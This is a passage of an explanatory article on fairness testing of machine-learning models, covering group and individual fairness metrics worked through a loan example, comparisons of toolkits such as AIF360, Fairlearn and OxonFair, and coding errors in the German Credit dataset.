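# Fairness-testing tools and benchmarks for machine-learning software: what they measure and how they are compared

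## What a fairness test measures

Fairness testing checks whether software treats people differently because of characteristics such as sex, race or age. The software is nearly always a machine-learning model, a program that has learned from past records to predict an outcome, such as whether a borrower will repay or a defendant will reoffend. Banks, employers and courts act on such predictions, and a model can learn whatever inequality its records contain. Psychometricians began to study the fairness of educational tests in the late 1960s, according to *Fairness Testing*, a survey of the field by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022). Software engineers took up the subject much later. Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in a paper also called *Fairness Testing*, presented Themis, the first program to generate tests for discrimination automatically.

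The protected attribute is the characteristic on which testers compare treatment, and the favourable outcome is the prediction that benefits the person. Most of the difficulty lies in defining equal treatment. Definitions measure different things, and a model can pass one while failing another.

### Counting decisions in two groups

*Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) gives the example of a bank whose model approves or refuses loans for 100 applicants, 60 in an orange group and 40 in a blue one. In the example, we know whether each applicant would repay. Each applicant therefore falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the model approves the loan and whether the applicant would repay it. The table of counts is called a confusion matrix.

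| | Orange group | Blue group |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 28 | 8 |
| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 12 | 12 |
| Would default, approved (false positives) | 8 | 4 |
| Would default, refused (true negatives) | 12 | 16 |
| All applicants | 60 | 40 |

Five rates come out of these counts, and almost every group metric compares one or more of them.

| Rate | Definition | Orange group | Blue group |
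|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Approved, as a share of all applicants | 36/60 = 0.60 | 12/40 = 0.30 |
| Base rate | Would repay, as a share of all applicants | 40/60 = 0.67 | 20/40 = 0.50 |
| True positive rate | Approved, as a share of those who would repay | 28/40 = 0.70 | 8/20 = 0.40 |
| False positive rate | Approved, as a share of those who would default | 8/20 = 0.40 | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| Precision | Would repay, as a share of those approved | 28/36 = 0.78 | 8/12 = 0.67 |

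(In their running text Garg and colleagues give the two false positive rates the other way round; their counts yield the values here.)

The base rate describes the applicants and would be the same whatever model the bank used. The selection rate is calculated from the decisions alone, regardless of who would repay. The other three rates combine decisions with outcomes, so they are only as accurate as the record of outcomes. A real bank's record is incomplete because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

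A fairness metric compares two groups' rates in a single number. The toolkit user names a privileged group, assumed to be favoured, and an unprivileged group to compare with it; here orange is privileged and blue unprivileged. The statistical parity difference is the unprivileged group's selection rate minus the privileged group's, 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30. Dividing the same two rates gives the disparate impact ratio, 0.50, which is a statistic and not a legal finding. The equal opportunity difference subtracts true positive rates in the same order, 0.40 − 0.70 = −0.30. The average odds difference averages the gaps in true and false positive rates, (−0.30 − 0.20)/2 = −0.25. Of the corresponding ideals, statistical parity requires equal selection rates between groups, equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, and equalized odds requires both the true and the false positive rates to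 be equal between groups.

All four numbers point the same way in this example. They need not. Suppose the bank had a perfect model, which approved exactly the people who would repay. Its selection rates would equal the base rates, 0.67 and 0.50, and the statistical parity difference would be −0.17 although the model had made no mistake about anyone. Garg and colleagues trace the conflict to an identity that holds within each group:

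precision = true positive rate × base rate ÷ selection rate

Precision equals the true positive rate times the base rate, divided by the selection rate. So if two groups have different base rates, a model that approves any creditworthy applicants cannot have the same true positive rate, selection rate and precision for both. It therefore cannot satisfy statistical parity, equalized odds and equal precision together. A tester who reports all three in this case will always find at least one failure, and has to decide beforehand which failure would matter.

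### Groups and individuals

The measures described so far test group fairness, which requires some statistic to be equal between groups. For example, a lender that approves 30% of each group satisfies statistical parity. Galhotra and colleagues show that such a lender can still treat the groups differently. If it approves a random 30% of purple applicants and the 30% of green applicants who have the most savings, the approval rates are equal, but savings affect the decision only for green applicants.

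Individual fairness is the requirement that similar people receive similar predictions. Dwork and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, gave it its standard form. They assume a distance *d* between people, measuring how much they differ for the task at hand, and a second distance *D* between the predictions those people receive (strictly, between probability distributions over outcomes). A model is fair if, for every pair of people *x* and *y*,

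*D*(prediction for *x*, prediction for *y*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*).

The weak point is *d*. Somebody has to say how alike two borrowers are, and the formula gives no help with that.

Most testers avoid the problem of deciding who counts as similar by using the least disputable case. Two applicants who are identical except for the protected attribute are surely similar, so a model should treat them alike. An input whose prediction changes when only the protected attribute changes is called an individual discriminatory instance. Galhotra and colleagues call this fault causal discrimination, and Chen and colleagues call it a violation of causal fairness. *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) rightly describes individual fairness as a generalization of this flip test, since the test checks only one kind of similar pair.

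Galhotra and colleagues turn the flip test into a causal score, the fraction of all possible inputs for which changing the attribute changes the decision. This score can be high even when the group gap is zero. For example, a loan model might have only four possible inputs: applications from a man and a woman with high savings and from a man and a woman with low savings. If the model approves the high-savings man and the low-savings woman and refuses the other two, half of each sex gets a loan, so the group gap is 0. But changing the applicant's sex reverses all four decisions, so the causal score is 1.

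Galhotra and colleagues prove that the group gap is never larger than the causal score when every possible input counts equally. In their example, 65% of purple applicants and 23% of green applicants are approved. Each financial profile occurs once in each colour, so a gap of 42 percentage points can arise only if at least 42% of profiles get different answers depending on colour.

This guarantee does not hold in real populations. If older people have higher incomes and larger savings, a model that reads only income and savings will lend to more of them, even though changing an applicant's age alone will never change a decision. Amazon's software for choosing where to offer free same-day delivery had this problem in 2016. It did not use race explicitly, but it left out minority neighbourhoods because other inputs correlated with race, so a flip test on race would have found nothing. To address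 this, counterfactual fairness, a stricter version of the flip test, also changes the features that depend causally on the protected attribute, but the tester needs to know those causal relations and usually does not. In practice, group tests and flip tests each catch faults that the other misses, so passing one is little evidence of passing the other.

### Toolkits and test generators

The two ideas of fairness have led to two kinds of software. One is the fairness toolkit, a library that computes metrics on existing data. Well-known examples are IBM's AIF360 and Fairlearn. The user supplies a table of people with the model's predictions and, for most metrics, the recorded outcomes, and the toolkit returns numbers like those worked out above. Many toolkits also include mitigation methods, which change the data, the training or the predictions to reduce the measured unfairness.

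A test generator creates artificial inputs, so it needs a model it can run but no records of real people. Themis starts from a schema, a list of the input fields and their permitted values. It generates a random applicant, runs the model, changes the protected attribute, then runs the model again and checks whether the decision changed. After enough repetitions, the share of decisions that changed estimates the causal score. Later generators mostly search for applicants whose decisions are likely to change, instead of drawing them at random.

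Almost all of the test generators in Chen and colleagues' survey look for individual discrimination. Chen and colleagues explain that testers can measure a gap between groups on data they already hold, but they usually have to create pairs of people who differ only in sex, because a dataset seldom contains such pairs.

Toolkits and generators both report percentages, but a toolkit's figure describes the people in the dataset, while a generator's describes all permitted inputs. Many of those inputs don't resemble any real person. Chen and colleagues give the example of a test case in which a ten-year-old receives a loan. Galhotra and colleagues let the user restrict the score to a sample that represents actual customers. They call the result apparent discrimination, and it can be higher or lower than the score over all inputs.

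### Fairness bugs and test oracles

A measurement is a test only if some result counts as failure. Borrowing from software testing, Chen and colleagues define a fairness bug as any imperfection in a system that makes its behaviour depart from the fairness condition it is meant to meet. The definition is deliberately relative to that condition, so the lender that draws lots among purple applicants has no bug under statistical parity but a serious one under individual fairness.

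A test oracle is the rule that decides whether a program has behaved correctly. The oracle for a calculator is simple because the tester knows that two and two make four. An oracle for a loan model is harder to define because nobody can state the correct decision for an invented applicant, and a single refusal is not evidence of discrimination by itself. Chen and colleagues find two ways to deal with this problem in the literature.

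A metamorphic relation is a rule for how a program's outputs must behave when its inputs change. For example, a tester can check a program that computes sines without knowing any correct values, because the results for *x* and π − *x* must agree. In fairness testing, the rule is that changing a loan applicant's sex must not change the decision. The tester can compare the two decisions without knowing whether the applicant would repay, so a generator can run thousands of tests unattended.

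The alternative to a metamorphic relation is a statistical measurement with a threshold. The tester computes, for example, the statistical parity difference and reports a bug if it is too far from zero. Chen and colleagues note that requiring exactly zero would be too strict, but they know of no settled method for choosing the threshold. Some researchers use a significance test instead. Metamorphic relations can also require a judgment about what counts as equal treatment. When a model outputs an interest rate, someone must decide how much the rate may differ between two applicants who differ only in a protected attribute. When it outputs text, testers use proxies, such as whether both answers have the same sentiment.

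### What researchers test, and what they leave alone

Three datasets appear throughout this work. Adult contains 48,842 records from the US census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS covers about 6,000 defendants from one Florida county, and the task is to predict who will reoffend. German Credit labels 1,000 bank customers as good or bad credit risks, and its coding has known defects.

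Two large surveys show how narrow the field's habits are. Chen and colleagues collected 100 papers on fairness testing, and the searches for their 2024 journal version ran into 2023. *Software Fairness* (Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues, 2022) has a wider scope and analyses 164 publications on fairness as a property of software, only 20 of which concern testing in the strict sense. Its October 2025 journal version covers the same number of publications, so it is best read as a description of the field in early 2022.

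Most fairness tests use tables of personal data. Of Chen and colleagues' 100 papers, 55 test models that take tabular input, 24 deal with text, 24 with images and about one with speech. In software-engineering venues, the tabular share is 79%. Sex or gender appears as a protected attribute in 89 papers, race in 57, age in 41, nationality in 8 and religion in 3. Soremekun and colleagues found that four datasets (Adult, German Credit, Bank Marketing and COMPAS) served more than half of the software-engineering papers they examined. They attribute this to convenience, since a column with two or three values is easy to flip. A method that does well in this literature has therefore usually been shown to work on a few small tables, which doesn't establish how well it works on speech or images.

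Soremekun and colleagues counted only 4 publications on fairness requirements and 2 on auditing. The shortage of work on requirements matters to anyone running a test, because testers need a requirement to decide whether a metric's value is a pass or a fail. Soremekun and colleagues also found few papers that considered combinations of attributes, such as being both old and female, and none in software engineering on whether a model stays fair as its owners retrain it. Chen and colleagues found no work testing the machine-learning frameworks on which models run, or the parts of a system outside the model, such as its user interface.

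Published counts differ on the balance between group and individual fairness. Chen and colleagues report an even split, with 46 papers on each and 8 on both. Nepomuceno and Petrillo (2025), in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness*, classified 95 studies from a search updated in September 2025 and found 56 on group fairness and 36 on individual fairness. This is weak evidence of a trend, because they searched a single database for papers containing both "software" and "fairness" and included many studies of mitigation, where group metrics are the norm. Dataset choices seem to have changed little, with Adult used in 48 studies, German Credit in 37 and COMPAS in 30. Of the 95 studies, 75 were concerned with finding bias and 21 with explaining it, and 82 had no author from industry.

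Neither of the two large surveys found any research on test adequacy, which concerns how much testing is enough. If a generator stops after a thousand inputs without finding discrimination, the model may be fair, or the inputs may have missed the cases where it discriminates. Some work on large language models has begun to address this problem. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) presents CAFFE, a framework that generates test cases for such models, and evaluates first how well those cases cover the relevant forms of bias, then how many fairness bugs they expose.

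## Choosing a toolkit

The loan example needed five rates and a few subtractions, which a spreadsheet can handle. A fairness toolkit does the same arithmetic for many groups and metrics at once. Toolkits differ mainly in what the user has to supply and how much they do beyond measuring.

### Inputs and outputs

IBM released AI Fairness 360 (AIF360), an open-source Python library, in 2018. *AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) describes a design in which everything passes through dataset objects. The user loads a table and states which columns hold the features, the outcome and the protected attribute, which outcome is favourable, and which group is privileged. The model's predictions go into a second dataset object, a copy of the first with predicted labels in place of the recorded ones.

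AIF360 groups its metrics by the dataset objects they take as input. Dataset metrics take one object and include the statistical parity difference, the disparate impact ratio and consistency, which checks whether people with similar features have similar labels. Classification metrics take two objects, one with the recorded outcomes and one with the predictions, and compare them. They include any measure that can be calculated from a confusion matrix, such as the equal opportunity and average odds differences. Distortion metrics measure how much a mitigation method has changed each person's record.

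The first two families share metric names, so a new user can easily confuse them. Suppose the bank in the loan example gives AIF360 its recorded outcomes and asks for dataset metrics. The statistical parity difference then compares base rates, which here are the rates at which each group repays, and comes to 0.50 − 0.67 = −0.17. The disparate impact ratio is 0.75. The classification metrics of the same names compare the rates at which the model approves each group, and come to −0.30 and 0.50. If a report gives "disparate impact" without specifying which labels were used, readers can't tell whether it refers to repayments or approvals.

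The library had more than 71 metrics at release. Bellamy and colleagues justify the number by arguing that no metric is best in every context, so the user must choose one with knowledge of the subject. That is reasonable, but it leaves the hardest decision to a user who may be new to fairness toolkits.

Fairlearn began at Microsoft in 2018 and has had independent governance since 2021. Its maintainers, Weerts, Dudík and colleagues, built its measurement tools around a class named MetricFrame (*Fairlearn*, 2023). The user passes it one or more metric functions, along with lists of the recorded outcomes, the predictions and each person's group. MetricFrame applies each function to each group separately and returns a table. For the bank, the table would have one row for orange applicants and one for blue, with a column for each rate the user requested. It can also compute differences or ratios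 between the rows. Fairlearn also has ready-made functions that return a single number for measures such as demographic parity, another name for statistical parity.

The table is more informative than the single number. A gap of 0.30 could come from approval rates of 0.60 and 0.30 or from rates of 0.95 and 0.65, and a blue applicant is much more likely to be approved at the second bank. Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) give similar advice in *OxonFair*, which presents a newer toolkit from the University of Oxford. They recommend that data scientists concentrate on its function for performance per group, which directly shows low accuracy or a low selection rate for a particular group, rather than on its separate functions for overall performance and standard fairness metrics.

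Aequitas, an audit toolkit first released in 2018, asks for the least. As Jesus, Saleiro and colleagues (2024), in *Aequitas Flow*, describe it, the user supplies a table with three columns: the model's score, the recorded label and the group. The user can pick a reference group, and the toolkit returns confusion-matrix metrics for every group, along with each group's disparity from the reference. It also has a "fairness tree", a series of questions that leads the user to a suitable metric. (A test generator also named Aequitas is a different program.)

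According to Delaney and colleagues, neither AIF360 nor Fairlearn can handle text or images. This matters more for mitigation than for measurement. Fairlearn's MetricFrame takes outcomes, predictions and groups, so it doesn't matter whether the model's input was a loan application or a photograph. A team could use it to measure a face-recognition model as long as somebody had recorded which group each person belongs to, which is often the harder part with photographs.

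### Mitigation and model selection

Developers of these toolkits usually divide mitigation methods by when they act. Pre-processing methods change the data before training. Fairlearn's CorrelationRemover, for example, transforms the features so that none of them correlates with the protected attribute. In-processing methods train the model under a fairness constraint, such as a limit on the difference between two groups' false negative rates. Post-processing methods change only the model's outputs, so they are the easiest to add to a model already in use.

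A common post-processing method sets a separate cut-off score for each group. This can equalize a group statistic almost exactly, but it makes the decision depend on the protected attribute. Suppose the bank approves orange applicants who score above 60 and blue applicants who score above 50. An applicant who scores 55 then gets the loan only if they are blue, which is an individual discriminatory instance by the definition in the previous section. A user who applies this method from a toolkit and then tests with a generator should expect the generator to find such cases.

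OxonFair works entirely by setting separate cut-offs for each group. The user names an objective, such as accuracy, and a constraint, such as a true positive rate gap below two percentage points. The program then searches for the combination of cut-offs that does best on the objective while meeting the constraint. Delaney and colleagues contrast this with AIF360, which offers many methods but mostly doesn't let the user choose which fairness criterion a method enforces.

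OxonFair also searches on validation data, which is held back from training. To show why this can matter, Delaney and colleagues trained a decision tree with default settings on the Adult census dataset and applied Fairlearn's in-processing method. The tree fitted its training data perfectly, so its true positive rate there was 100% in every group and the method had no gap to correct. On new data, accuracy was 81% and the gap in true positive rates between groups was 8.8 percentage points. OxonFair had the same accuracy with a gap of 1.1 points. In a test on heart-attack patients with a stronger model, Fairlearn's gap was 11.8 points and OxonFair's was 2.9, though OxonFair was two points less accurate.

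The developers ran these comparisons themselves, with settings that suit their argument, since few practitioners would let a decision tree memorize its data. Their runtime results are more mixed. On Adult with two racial groups, Fairlearn took 20 seconds and OxonFair's search took 0.04, but the search grows exponentially with the number of groups, and with five groups Fairlearn took 47 seconds and OxonFair 43. With three groups, Fairlearn left a smaller selection-rate gap than OxonFair, 0.7% against 2.1%. The lesson about overfitting still applies to every toolkit, including those that only measure fairness, because a fairness metric computed on training data can be zero even when the model is unfair to people outside that data.

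Two other projects help users choose among many models. *Fairkit-learn*, by Johnson, Bartola and colleagues, builds on AIF360 and scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning. It trains and evaluates up to thousands of models and shows the Pareto-optimal ones, those that no other model beats on fairness without losing on quality. Aequitas Flow, the 2024 extension of Aequitas, automates whole experiments. The user lists the datasets, the mitigation methods and the range of settings to try in a configuration file. The program then splits the data, searches the settings, audits every resulting model and plots the trade-offs, with confidence intervals when the user wants to compare methods.

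| Toolkit | Metrics | Mitigation methods | Supported tasks | Latest dated sign of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIF360 | Over 71 at release, for data and for models | 9 at release, more than 10 by 2024 | Mainly binary classification on tables; some regression | Growth in methods between 2018 and 2024 |
| Fairlearn | Any metric function, per group; ready-made gaps and ratios | About 5, before, during or after training | Classification and regression | Active development in 2023 |
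| Aequitas (audit) | Confusion-matrix metrics per group, with disparities from a reference group | None | Binary classification | New release in 2024 |
| Aequitas Flow | Those of the audit toolkit | 15 methods | Binary classification on tables | New in 2024 |
| Fairkit-learn | All those of scikit-learn and AIF360 | AIF360's pre- and post-processing methods | Models from scikit-learn and AIF360 | Conference paper in 2022 |
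| OxonFair | Any measure built from the four confusion-matrix counts | 1, separate cut-offs per group | Binary classification on tables, text and images | New in 2024 |

The last column comes from published papers, which go out of date quickly because a project can stall or revive within months. Before installing a toolkit, a user should check the project's page for the dates of the last release and the last code change.

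### What the reviews compared

Developers often publish feature tables in which their own toolkit has the most features, and these tables need checking. Jesus and colleagues say that AIF360 and Fairlearn users need outside packages even to split a dataset, but Bellamy and colleagues describe a function in AIF360's dataset object that does this. A more specific and useful complaint from Jesus and colleagues is that one AIF360 mitigation class, DisparateImpactRemover, leaves most of the standard functions it inherits unimplemented, so a user who swaps one method for another may have to rewrite code.

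Independent reviews have mostly focused on how well toolkits suit their users. Lee and Singh (2021), in *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, compared six toolkits, including AIF360 and Google's What-If Tool. They held an exploratory focus group, compared the toolkits' features, interviewed practitioners who had dealt with fairness problems, and surveyed a wider audience to check the results. Practitioners found the toolkits hard to learn and got little help in choosing a metric. Some results were too detailed and others too simplified, and non-technical colleagues needed both kinds explained to them. The toolkits covered only part of the process of building a model and were hard to fit into an existing one. In the study, Fairlearn was among the most user-friendly toolkits and AIF360 was the least. Lee and Singh also warn that a badly designed toolkit "could engender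 false confidence in flawed algorithms".

*Towards Fairness in Practice* (2021) presents a rubric for evaluating fairness toolkits, based on survey and interview answers from twenty machine-learning practitioners who used toolkits to make critical decisions in a simulated scenario. Testing toolkits this way is closer to real use than comparing feature lists, although nobody outside the simulation depended on the decisions.

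*From Literature to Practice* (Nguyen, de Lima and colleagues, 2024) reports the poorest results for usability. The researchers allowed two hours for each of the 41 tools listed in Chen and colleagues' survey of fairness testing, about as long as they expected a professional tester to spend trying a new tool. A tool passed if they could install it and work out how to use it in that time, consulting the research paper if necessary. Two researchers assessed the tools separately and then reconciled their findings. Only five passed: LTDD, Fairea, scikit-fairness, FairRepair and RULER. The rest had broken links, outdated code, conflicting dependencies or too few instructions.

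Nguyen and colleagues then examined the five for installation, interface, documentation, updates and the range of data they accept. All five required some knowledge of Python and machine learning, and none had a user interface. Four had not been updated since their research projects ended, and those four worked mostly on the benchmark datasets from their papers. Only scikit-fairness had regular releases and accepted most binary classification data.

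The study is good evidence that a tester who downloads the code behind a fairness-testing paper will probably fail to run it, but it is much weaker evidence about the large toolkits. The 41 tools on its list are largely research prototypes, many of them test generators or programs for repairing models, and neither Fairlearn nor the Aequitas audit toolkit is among them. AIF360 is on the list and failed, but Nguyen and colleagues do not give reasons for individual tools. LTDD, which passed, needs AIF360, so the researchers did manage to install AIF360.

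Two studies of code repositories give a better idea of how long projects last. In *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025) started from 10 known projects and searched GitHub for terms such as "AI fairness" and "bias mitigation". They kept the relevant projects among the top ten results for each term, which gave 62. Two authors independently categorized these from their documentation and source code, then settled their disagreements. Of the 62 projects, 30 only detect bias and 32 also mitigate it. Most (52) support classification, while 34 support regression and 10 support language models and other text processing. Only 32% were active as of 2024, meaning their code had changed within the past year.

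Mim, Vares and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?*, studied nearly the same collection (the paper gives its size as 50, 61 and 62 in different places) and measured the time from each project's first code change to its last. They found that 53% of the projects became inactive within three years and that those from companies and other non-academic organizations had the most consistent upkeep. This favours toolkits backed by an institution or a broad group of maintainers, though code changes are a crude measure of upkeep. A small library that computes five rates correctly may need no changes for a year, but it can stop installing if the packages it depends on change, which happened to many of the tools in Nguyen and colleagues' study.

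### Whether the numbers are right

*Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022), a study of how toolkits portray the work of AI ethics, observes that earlier reviews of such toolkits mainly looked at usability and functionality. The later studies of tools and repositories do the same. Their criteria would reveal missing instructions, but the reviewers never compared a toolkit's output with a known answer. A toolkit could therefore rank first in every review and still compute a metric incorrectly, for example by dividing by the wrong total.

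Running the same predictions through several toolkits and comparing the values would directly test whether the toolkits agree. Some published experiments seem similar but compare other things. Delaney and colleagues ran Fairlearn and OxonFair on the same data, but they compared the models produced after mitigation, so any difference reflects the mitigation methods. Johnson, Bartola and colleagues had 54 students work with scikit-learn, AIF360 and Fairkit-learn, and found that those using Fairkit-learn produced models with a better balance of fairness and quality. These models were at most 67% fairer and 10% more accurate than those the students would probably train with scikit-learn, which has no fairness metrics. The study is evidence that seeing the trade-offs helps people choose a model. It cannot verify AIF360's calculations, because Fairkit-learn takes its fairness metrics from AIF360.

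AIF360's developers run a test suite on its code, and users of popular open-source libraries report bugs, so a gross error in a basic metric is unlikely. A mistake by the user is much more likely. Running the toolkit on the 100 applicants in the loan example catches both kinds of error, because the output should match the metric values worked out earlier. If the user has marked refusal as the favourable outcome by mistake, the "selection rates" become 0.40 and 0.70, and the statistical parity difference and disparate impact ratio change from −0.30 and 0.50 to +0.30 and 1.75. If the user has instead passed recorded outcomes where predictions belong, the difference and ratio are −0.17 and 0.75.

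Some differences between toolkits are only matters of convention. For example, Fairlearn's MetricFrame doesn't take a privileged group as input, so it reports the gap in selection rates as 0.30, without a sign.

### Whether testers use them

Less is known about how fairness toolkits are used than about their features, but the available evidence suggests that they have not become part of ordinary testing. For *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025), de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues interviewed 22 people at one large South American software company in June and July 2024. Nine were data scientists and only four were testers. They worked on four projects: a sign-language translator, predictive models for the energy industry, language models for education and a face-recognition system. The interviews lasted 15 to 25 minutes. The researchers used GPT-4 Omni to extract relevant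 passages from the transcripts, checked a sample against the originals, and grouped the passages into themes by hand.

Most of the testing was improvised. Teams ran a model, looked at the results, adjusted it and tried again. They altered photographs or generated synthetic ones to cover people missing from the data. When they used metrics, they usually chose accuracy, precision and recall, which reveal a difference between groups only if calculated separately for each group. The special tools participants described were mostly generative models, used to create extra data or look for patterns. Participants complained of poor data, short deadlines, gaps in their teams' knowledge and a lack of suitable tools and metrics.

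The participants' complaint about tools was at least partly justified, because three of the four projects dealt with images, video or language, while most of the fairness toolkits are built for tabular data. Some participants may also not have known what was available. The study covered a single company and its sample began with volunteers, so we can't tell from it how common any of these practices are elsewhere.

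*Bita* (Johnson, Magalhaes and de Souza Santos, 2025) presents a chatbot of the same name for software testers, which combines a large language model with a searchable collection of fairness research. A tester describes a system in ordinary language, and the chatbot lists possible sources of bias, checks a test plan for missing groups, or drafts a charter (a short brief for an open-ended testing session). For a sign-language translator, it flagged that the test plan had no older signers and no variation in signing speed. For a "smart lipstick" product, it suggested tests across skin tones and for people with limited motor control.

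These suggestions are sensible and address the planning stage, where toolkits offer little. Because Bita works from a description, it can flag possible gaps but cannot measure them. The evaluation covered two systems with fixed prompts and no professional testers, which is too limited to show that Bita would increase adoption.

The paper's comparison with existing tools is also unreliable. According to the text, 39 of 42 tools detect bias and 14 help to evaluate tests, but the accompanying table lists 41 existing tools and marks only 22 "Yes" for bias detection and none for test evaluation. AIF360 is marked "No" for bias detection, although it has dozens of bias metrics. Several of the criteria, such as a conversational interface, describe Bita, so the other tools were bound to fail them. Anyone choosing a toolkit from a published table should first try the function they need.

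### Matching the toolkit to the job

An auditor who has a finished model's decisions but no access to its code can use either the Aequitas audit toolkit or Fairlearn's MetricFrame, since both work from outcomes, predictions and groups. Aequitas is the better starting point for someone who wants help choosing a metric. Fairlearn is better for someone who already has a measure in mind, such as the average error in predicted income, which Aequitas does not cover because predicting income is a regression task.

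A data scientist who is still building the model also has to consider mitigation. Fairlearn is the natural first choice for a scikit-learn model, because it follows the same conventions and its users found it relatively easy to use. OxonFair is worth trying when the model fits its training data almost perfectly, or when the input is text or images. However, it uses a separate cut-off for each group, so it needs either each applicant's group at the moment of decision or a second model that guesses it. The organization may find either unacceptable, so the data scientist should settle that question before comparing results.

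Researchers have more use for a broad toolkit. AIF360 has the widest choice of published metrics and methods but takes more work to learn. Aequitas Flow has a narrower range but makes it easier to give every method the same data splits and amount of tuning, which a meaningful comparison requires.

A tester who wants to know whether changing an applicant's sex would change the decision needs a test generator, or a short script that flips the attribute and runs the model again. Given Nguyen and colleagues' experience, it is wise to set a time limit for getting a research prototype to run, and to write the script if the prototype isn't running by then.

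Anyone who expects to repeat a test for years should record the toolkit's version with every result and keep the 100 loan applicants as a permanent check. A change in those applicants' results after an upgrade comes from the software rather than the model.

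## Checking the test data, with German Credit as the example

A toolkit can calculate every rate correctly and still give a wrong answer if a column in the data doesn't contain what its label indicates. In the best-known case, German Credit, a toolkit will produce a number comparing women with men even though the data don't show which borrowers were women.

### A thousand loans from the 1970s

The records come from a regional bank in southern Germany and cover loans from 1973 to 1975. Each of the 1,000 rows describes one borrower in 20 columns, including the purpose and length of the loan, the borrower's savings, job and age, and whether they had a telephone. The outcome is recorded as "good" if the borrower kept to the contract and "bad" otherwise. Hans Hofmann donated the data to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection at the University of California, Irvine. The repository's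 release, *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994), is still the popular one.

Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* that everyone in the German Credit data had already received a loan. A model trained on these records therefore learns which approved borrowers repay, but nothing about the people the bank refused. If the bank was stricter with some group in the 1970s, the members it approved would be unusually safe borrowers, and the recorded outcomes would hide this.

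The sample has 700 good loans and 300 bad ones. Bad loans were much rarer in the bank's actual business, but whoever drew the sample took extra ones to balance the two outcomes. The overall base rate of 70% therefore depends on how the sample was drawn. Suppose that the 100 applicants in the loan example came from a sample with five times too many defaulters. In reality, the orange group would have 4 defaulters for every 40 people who repay, and the blue group 4 for every 20. The real base rates would be 0.91 and 0.83, with a difference of −0.08 and a ratio of 0.92, compared with −0.17 and 0.75 in the sample. The true and false positive rates would stay the same, provided the sampler chose at random among good loans and among bad ones, because each rate is calculated from only good loans or only bad ones.

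The UCI page also says that the data require a cost matrix, under which approving a bad borrower costs 5 and refusing a good one costs 1. If a borrower repays with probability *p*, the average cost is 5(1 − *p*) for approval and *p* for refusal, so the lender should approve only when *p* is above 5/6 (about 0.83). Approving all 1,000 people would cost 1,500, while refusing them all would cost 700. By default, most classifiers approve anyone with *p* above 0.5. A study that keeps this default tests a much lower approval threshold than the cost matrix implies.

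### The column that does not record sex

German Credit records sex and marital status in a single column. The 1994 description lists five codes: divorced or separated men; divorced, separated or married women; single men; married or widowed men; and single women. Each code seems to belong to one sex, so sex looks easy to extract.

In 2019 the statistician Ulrike Grömping checked this description against other German-language sources and found that it was wrong. The second code covers both single men and women who were not single. Widowed women are hard to place because the code table doesn't list them in any female category. Nobody can recover the borrowers' sex from this column. The UCI Machine Learning Repository hosts Grömping's corrected version as *South German Credit* (2019) and warns there of "severe errors" in the older coding.

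A study that follows the 1994 table counts single men as women, which can reverse the direction of the measured bias. Suppose a lender approves 80% of people who are or have been married and 60% of single people, whatever their sex. Its applicants are 100 married women, 100 married men and 100 single men. It approves 80% of the women and 70% of the men, so the statistical parity difference, with men as the privileged group, is +0.10. Under the 1994 codes, the single men are grouped with the women. The "female" selection rate falls to 70%, the "male" rate rises to 80%, and the difference becomes −0.10, so the lender appears to favour men even though its decisions are the same.

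We can't tell how large the error is in the real data, because measuring it would require the missing information. Fabris and colleagues say that experiments using a sex variable from German Credit "should be considered noisy at best". This also applies to flip tests. If a generator changes the supposed sex column and the decision changes, the model does depend on that column, but the column mixes sex with marital status.

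The two codes in the foreign-worker column are swapped, which is a simpler fault. As a result, the 1994 table lists fewer than 5% of the borrowers at this German bank as German. Fabris and colleagues consider the error harmless for numerical results, since a model treats the codes as arbitrary symbols, though it spoils any attempt to explain what the model does. The error also affects signed metrics. If a tester relies on the 1994 table and names the "non-foreign" group as privileged, that group is really the foreign workers, so the statistical parity difference has the wrong sign. The difference also has a large sampling error, because one of the two groups has fewer than 50 people.

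### Seven years after the correction

The correction has spread slowly. In August 2026 the UCI Machine Learning Repository page for the 1994 version still listed the old codes, without a warning. Verma and Rubin's 2018 comparison of fairness definitions used the faulty variable before the correction came out, but Fabris and colleagues list eight papers from 2020 and 2021 that used it afterwards. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) repeats the mistake by listing sex, along with age, as a protected attribute of German Credit.

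A recent example is *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026), which appeared at FAccT, a major conference on fairness in computing. It studies lending policies that balance the lender's profit against the welfare of borrowers in different groups. For German Credit, it takes gender from the old codes, counting "male single" and "male divorced/separated" as men and the corresponding female categories as women, so its "women" include single men. One of the paper's policies applies a nearly fixed cut-off to one gender and a partly random one to the other. A bank that copied this policy would therefore randomize loan decisions for the wrong people.

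Their theorems don't depend on this dataset, and they also report results on two synthetic datasets and a large set of consumer loans. However, the German Credit model also generalizes poorly. It correctly classified 98% of the people in its training data but only 72% of new people, and approving everybody would be correct for roughly 70%.

Other recent work has the same problem. *Measuring and Mitigating Bias in Code Generated by Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version with only nine attributes and treats sex as the protected one. *I think this is fair* (2025), a study of how people judge a model's fairness, let participants consult a list of features that included each applicant's gender. The version people get can depend on the software they use. RDocumentation, a site that documents packages for the R programming language, describes one copy of German Credit with a ready-made "Male"/"Female"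 column and another that follows Grömping's correction.

### One dataset, several protected groups

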